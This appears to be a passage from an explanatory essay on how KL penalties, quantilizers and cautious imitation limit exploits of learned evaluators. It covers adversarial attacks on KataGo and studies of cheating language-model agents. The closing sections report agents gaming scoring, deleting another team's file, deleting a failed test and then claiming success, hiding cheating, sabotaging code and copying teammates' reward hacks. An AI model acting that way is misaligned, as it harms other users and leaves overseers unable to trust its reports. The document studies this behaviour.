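Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero. If θ is this probability at each step and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³

The bound is finite but very large. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, it is about 4.8 × 10^19. At one action a second, the imitator could spend 1.5 trillion years asking at every step without exceeding the bound.

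The imitator did far better in a small simulation. A travel agent chose restaurant features for three demanding clients, and the imitator began with 531,441 candidate models of the agent's choices. The simulation ran for 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which included a client request. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, the candidates always included the true model, and real people are much harder to describe.

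In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum discussion of this imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the number of questions could be unworkable. Suppose there are N equally weighted candidates, only one of them right, and N decisions to make. In one decision, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action. In each of the others, a single wrong candidate makes a different prediction from the rest. Every decision therefore splits the candidates one against N − 1, and the imitator has to ask every time because it can't tell which decision is the dangerous one. The number of questions then grows as 1/w, where w is the right candidate's weight, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a person.

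Michael Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong candidates. The lasting problem would be candidates that predict the person accurately until a critical moment and then predict something harmful, so the number of questions would depend on their weight relative to the true model's. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a rule based on this. If the harmful candidates have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ, the imitator can act without asking whenever one action leads by more than ε. For a predictable person with two possible actions, this takes roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 110 instead of 100,000 when ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/100,000.

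Christiano agreed that the rule settled this simplified case but doubted that ε/δ would be small. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, a harmful candidate could easily be 100 bits shorter than the true one, and the ratio would be about 2^100. Cohen expected the harmful candidates to be longer, since they must compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Nobody knows how to measure either weight, so the dispute remains open.

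### Limits on usefulness and the lack of tests

Even a perfect version of this imitator would, like a quantilizer, limit what a system can achieve. In a reply to Cohen and colleagues on LessWrong, one commenter argued that rewards can take a system further than examples of behaviour can, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when nobody would have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance that falls short of the best possible. A system may also find no acceptable action, in which case it has to stop or ask.

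Nobody appears to have built the imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could stand in for the leading candidates, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Another LessWrong commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that mislead a classifier. The commenter's proposal, which also seems to be untested, was to apply the KL penalty both to individual tokens and to summaries of the whole text, since a strange conversation might look ordinary token by token.

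Developers can apply the same caution to the evaluator instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give cautious scores. Training with a KL penalty produced a much better policy than training without one when the original reward model was used, but training without the penalty produced the better policy when the cautious reward model was used. Safety then depends on the reward model being cautious about every exploit that the search can reach, rather than on how well the base policy imitates people.

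### Cloned policies that are too certain

Learned imitations can also have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose base policy was a neural network trained to copy an expert. For each state, the network predicted an average action and a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The variance should have been largest in states far from the demonstrations, but it fell almost to zero there.

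This makes the KL penalty explode. If the robot's average action differs from the base policy's by x, and the base policy has variance σ², the divergence contains the term

x²/(2σ²)

For x = 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The pull towards the base policy grows in the same way, even where the base policy's action is a bad guess. When Rudner and colleagues reduced the variance while keeping the average actions fixed, learning became unstable, slowed down or failed.

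They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. To isolate the effect of the variance, they gave several base policies the same average actions, which alone opened a door in about 80% of attempts. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks trained to estimate uncertainty, the robot's success rate after reinforcement learning reached at most 20% and later fell. With the Gaussian process's variance, it rose to nearly 100%. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not fix the networks' results, because it limited the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulled the robot towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

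The Gaussian process takes longer to compute. With 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each from HalfCheetah, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. On that task, though, it learned as well from one demonstration as from all 15, and a round with one demonstration took 16 seconds.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a possible parallel in language models. When its researchers penalised a mathematics model for departing from the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly, so they measured the penalty from the best version reached during training instead. A very strong penalty discouraged all changes, useful or not. They did not test whether the base model's overconfidence caused the deterioration.

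Rudner and colleagues want a base policy that is uncertain in unfamiliar states, so that the robot is free to explore. Exploring was safe in the door task because the reward recorded whether the door had actually opened. With a learned evaluator, the same freedom would let a search choose whatever the evaluator overrated in those states, which is the danger Cohen and colleagues describe. Their cautious imitator would ask for help there instead of exploring.

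## Priors that share the evaluator's mistakes or learn them

A prior keeps a search away from an exploit only while the prior assigns the exploit a low probability. This protection can fail even when the search stays very close to the prior. The prior and the evaluator may have learned the same mistake, so that the prior assigns a high probability to the exploit or a low probability to the reply that would refute it. Developers may have retrained the prior on the results of earlier searches, which can teach it the exploits those searches found. Or the prior may already select the exploit often before the search begins.

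### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. A single neural network supplies both its prior and its evaluator. The network's final layers split into a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The program plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have saved these groups, yet KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost one, often until the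 move before.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search clearly helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games. The difference between the last two rows could be chance.

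Wang and colleagues also took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits per move, and tested it on the last position in each that it could still have won. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000. However, these games were against an early version of the attacking program, which had trained against searches of at most 256 visits, while the final version trained against searches of up to 131,072. KataGo lost games to the final version at a million visits, and in five positions from those games it still chose a losing move after a billion.

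The final version set slower traps. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the early version. Two extra moves can make a trap much harder to find. If each move in the line leading to the capture gets a tenth of the visits at its position, one simulation in a million reaches the end of a six-move line, and one in 100 million reaches the end of an eight-move line. Search finds an exploit much more easily if the damage is immediate. Wang and colleagues' first attacking program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game at once, and KataGo needed only 32 visits per move to resist it.

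### What the Go games show about the prior

KataGo's games without search are the most informative about its prior, because its moves came straight from the policy head. It lost every one. The policy head therefore favoured losing moves in games that the value head scored as almost certainly won, so both were wrong together. In the small games that Grupen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the policy often favoured the winning move where the evaluator predicted defeat, so a disagreement between them could reveal an error. Holding KataGo's search closer to the prior would probably have made it lose more often, since it did worst when it followed the prior exactly. The prior may also have kept the search from finding the refutation if it gave the capturing moves low probabilities, as AlphaGo's prior did with Lee Sedol's 78th move.

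The mistake may come from layers that the prior and the evaluator share. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring of stones and one with the ring broken. Activity differed clearly in a few channels at layer 26, out of about 40 layers, and later training on ring-shaped groups changed the same channels. Layer 26 comes before the network splits into separate heads for the prior and the evaluator, so an error there can reach both.

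Separate networks might not have avoided the problem, though. The policy head learns from searches that use the value head's scores, so the evaluator's errors can pass into the prior through training alone. The win rates also don't show how much of the failure at ten million visits came from the prior and how much from the evaluator. Replacing the prior with one trained on human games would help separate the two, because people easily recognise the danger. Even then, the search might ignore a good defensive move if the evaluator scored every other move as a win too.

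Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, share KataGo's blind spot. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Comparing the scores of several such programs would therefore not reliably expose the error.

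### Defences that did not generalise

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added a defence by starting a small share of the practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attacking program soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated nine times between training KataGo to resist an attacker and training the attacker to win again. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which works mainly through neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results of attackers trained against each defended program.

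| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers received different amounts of training. It does show that none of them removed the weakness.

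KataGo learned to resist the particular attacks it trained against. In the nine-round experiment, it quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Search protected this version more than it had protected the original KataGo, since the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

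Most of the successful attacks still relied on ring-shaped groups, with variations that made little difference to human players. One exception exploited an unrelated mistake and won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version. The vision transformer's losses show that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The main obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

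### Retraining the prior on search results

Self-play also changes what the prior represents, because KataGo and AlphaZero train it to imitate their searches' choices and then use it to guide the next search. This loop is a form of expert iteration, in which the trained network makes the next search stronger.

The total change over many rounds can far exceed the limit on each round if each limit is measured from the most recently retrained policy. Suppose each round can make an action at most 10 times as probable. Ten rounds could then make it 10^10 times as probable, so an action that people would take once in ten billion cases could become certain.

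With quantilizers, this can do harm quickly. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so two rounds at q = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at q = 0.01. In the invented case with one exploit in ten thousand, the true value is 0.90 after the first round, about 0 after the second, −9.1 after the third and −100 after the fourth.

KL penalties accumulate in a similar way. The best policy after one round multiplies each option's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the evaluator's score and β is the penalty's weight. If training then resets the base policy to the new model and keeps the same evaluator, k rounds multiply the original probability by

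(e^(r/β))^k = e^(r/(β/k))

apart from the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the result of a single round with a weight of β/k. When the exploit scores 5, one round at β = 5 raises its probability only from 0.01% to 0.03%. Ten rounds are equivalent to one at β = 0.5, which raises it to 57% and lowers the true value to −57. No round moves the policy more than 0.11 nats from that round's base policy, but the final policy is 4.8 nats from the original.

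Some current methods update the base policy during training so that an outdated one doesn't hold back improvement. GARDO, the image-training method, resets it periodically, and ARMOR measures its penalty from the best version of the model so far. A developer using such a method can still track total drift by recording the divergence from the original model.

These calculations assume the evaluator never changes. If people label the new policy's actions between rounds, small steps can be an advantage. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 actions before each quantilizer round in the invented case. The chance of finding at least one exploit is about 10% before the first round, 63% before the second and over 99.99% before the third. By then the average true value has fallen to about 0, but not yet to −100, so the developer has time to correct the evaluator if they can recognise the exploit.

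Go programs get correct labels automatically, because the rules determine who won each game. These labels correct the evaluator only in the kinds of positions that the games reach. The ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges are very rare in normal play, which probably explains why the mistake survived so much training.

### Small steps that preserve alignment

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, argued that a loop like AlphaGo Zero's could produce a powerful system that remains aligned, meaning it tries to do what its designers want. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function that captures what people care about, and it is unclear where to get one. This loop instead needs a procedure for improving a policy, which Christiano calls amplification.

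In Go, the amplification is tree search. For a system that answers questions, it could be calling the system many times, first to break a question into parts and then to answer each part. Training then teaches the system to give the improved answer directly, a step called distillation, and the loop repeats.

The safety argument works by induction. If the first policy is aligned and every round preserves alignment, the policy is still aligned after any number of rounds. The policy can therefore move arbitrarily far from the first one without losing the guarantee, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee weakens as the density ratio grows.

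The condition has to hold almost exactly in each round because small increases compound. If each round makes harmful actions 10% more common, they become 2.6 times as common after 10 rounds and about 14,000 times as common after 100, as long as they remain rare. A developer could easily miss a 10% increase in a rare event.

Christiano accepted that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment. One commenter argued that this is because such a search maximises a fixed function, and optimising an imperfect function strongly enough leads away from what people want. But Christiano thought that letting a system think for longer might preserve alignment, or even improve it, if the system started close enough to aligned.

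Another commenter argued that distillation was the harder problem. Even if the amplified answers are good, a network trained to copy them may learn something different that happens to match them on the training examples. The Go experiments give this concern some support. KataGo practised on many positions with ring-shaped groups, where it could learn the right moves, and still failed on slight variations.

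### Language models that already cheat

Limiting departures from the base policy gives little protection if the base policy often takes the exploit. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, lists cheating rates for 20 language models working as agents. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as interfering with the scoring, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or doing something without permission. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

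The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. The table below shows what different limits would allow if each model were the base policy for a further search. The best-of-10 column assumes that the evaluator always scores cheating above honest work. The last column gives the KL divergence needed to make cheating certain.

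| Base policy | Cheating rate | Density ratio at most 10 | Best-of-10 | KL for certain cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 7.7% | 4.8 nats |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41% | 34% | 3.2 nats |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80% | 57% | 2.5 nats |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 100% | 87% | 1.7 nats |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.7 nats |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% | over 99.9% | 0.5 nats |

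Even the lowest starting rate allows cheating in 8% of runs. Once the starting rate reaches 10%, a cap of 10 allows cheating in every run.

The calculation also treats each model's average as its rate in every scenario. Suppose a model with an average of 0.8% cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A cap of 10 would then let it cheat every time in that scenario. The average would rise only to 4%, but the cap would give no protection in the one scenario where the model already cheated.

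The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating when it tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. These studies define and measure misconduct differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

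What a model has just read can also change the starting rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did.

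In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This 22-fold difference is larger than the increase a search could cause under a cap of 10. The cap would not prevent it, because the cap compares the search with the base policy in the same context, and the neighbour's message also raises the base policy's rate of cheating.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

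These tests used released models, which developers had trained further after pretraining, usually with reinforcement learning. So the results don't show how often a model trained only to imitate human text would cheat. Such a model would probably cheat sometimes, since people cheat and write about how to do it. But cheating rates varied widely between the tested models, and pretraining data probably differ much less between developers, which suggests that later training has a large effect.

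In work published in November 2025, Anthropic studied how reinforcement learning can make known cheats common. It gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or the prompt, and then trained the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other settings, where it sometimes tried to sabotage code. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. After such training, a model's behavior partly reflects what an earlier search found, even if the model began as an imitation of people.

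The choice of base policy matters as much as the size of the cap. Suppose a pretrained model would use a cheat once in 10,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning has raised the rate to 8%. A tenfold cap measured from the pretrained model limits the cheat to 0.1% of attempts, while the same cap measured from the later model allows up to 80%. However, measuring from the pretrained model also limits honest success to 1% if that model completes the task honestly only once in 1,000 attempts.
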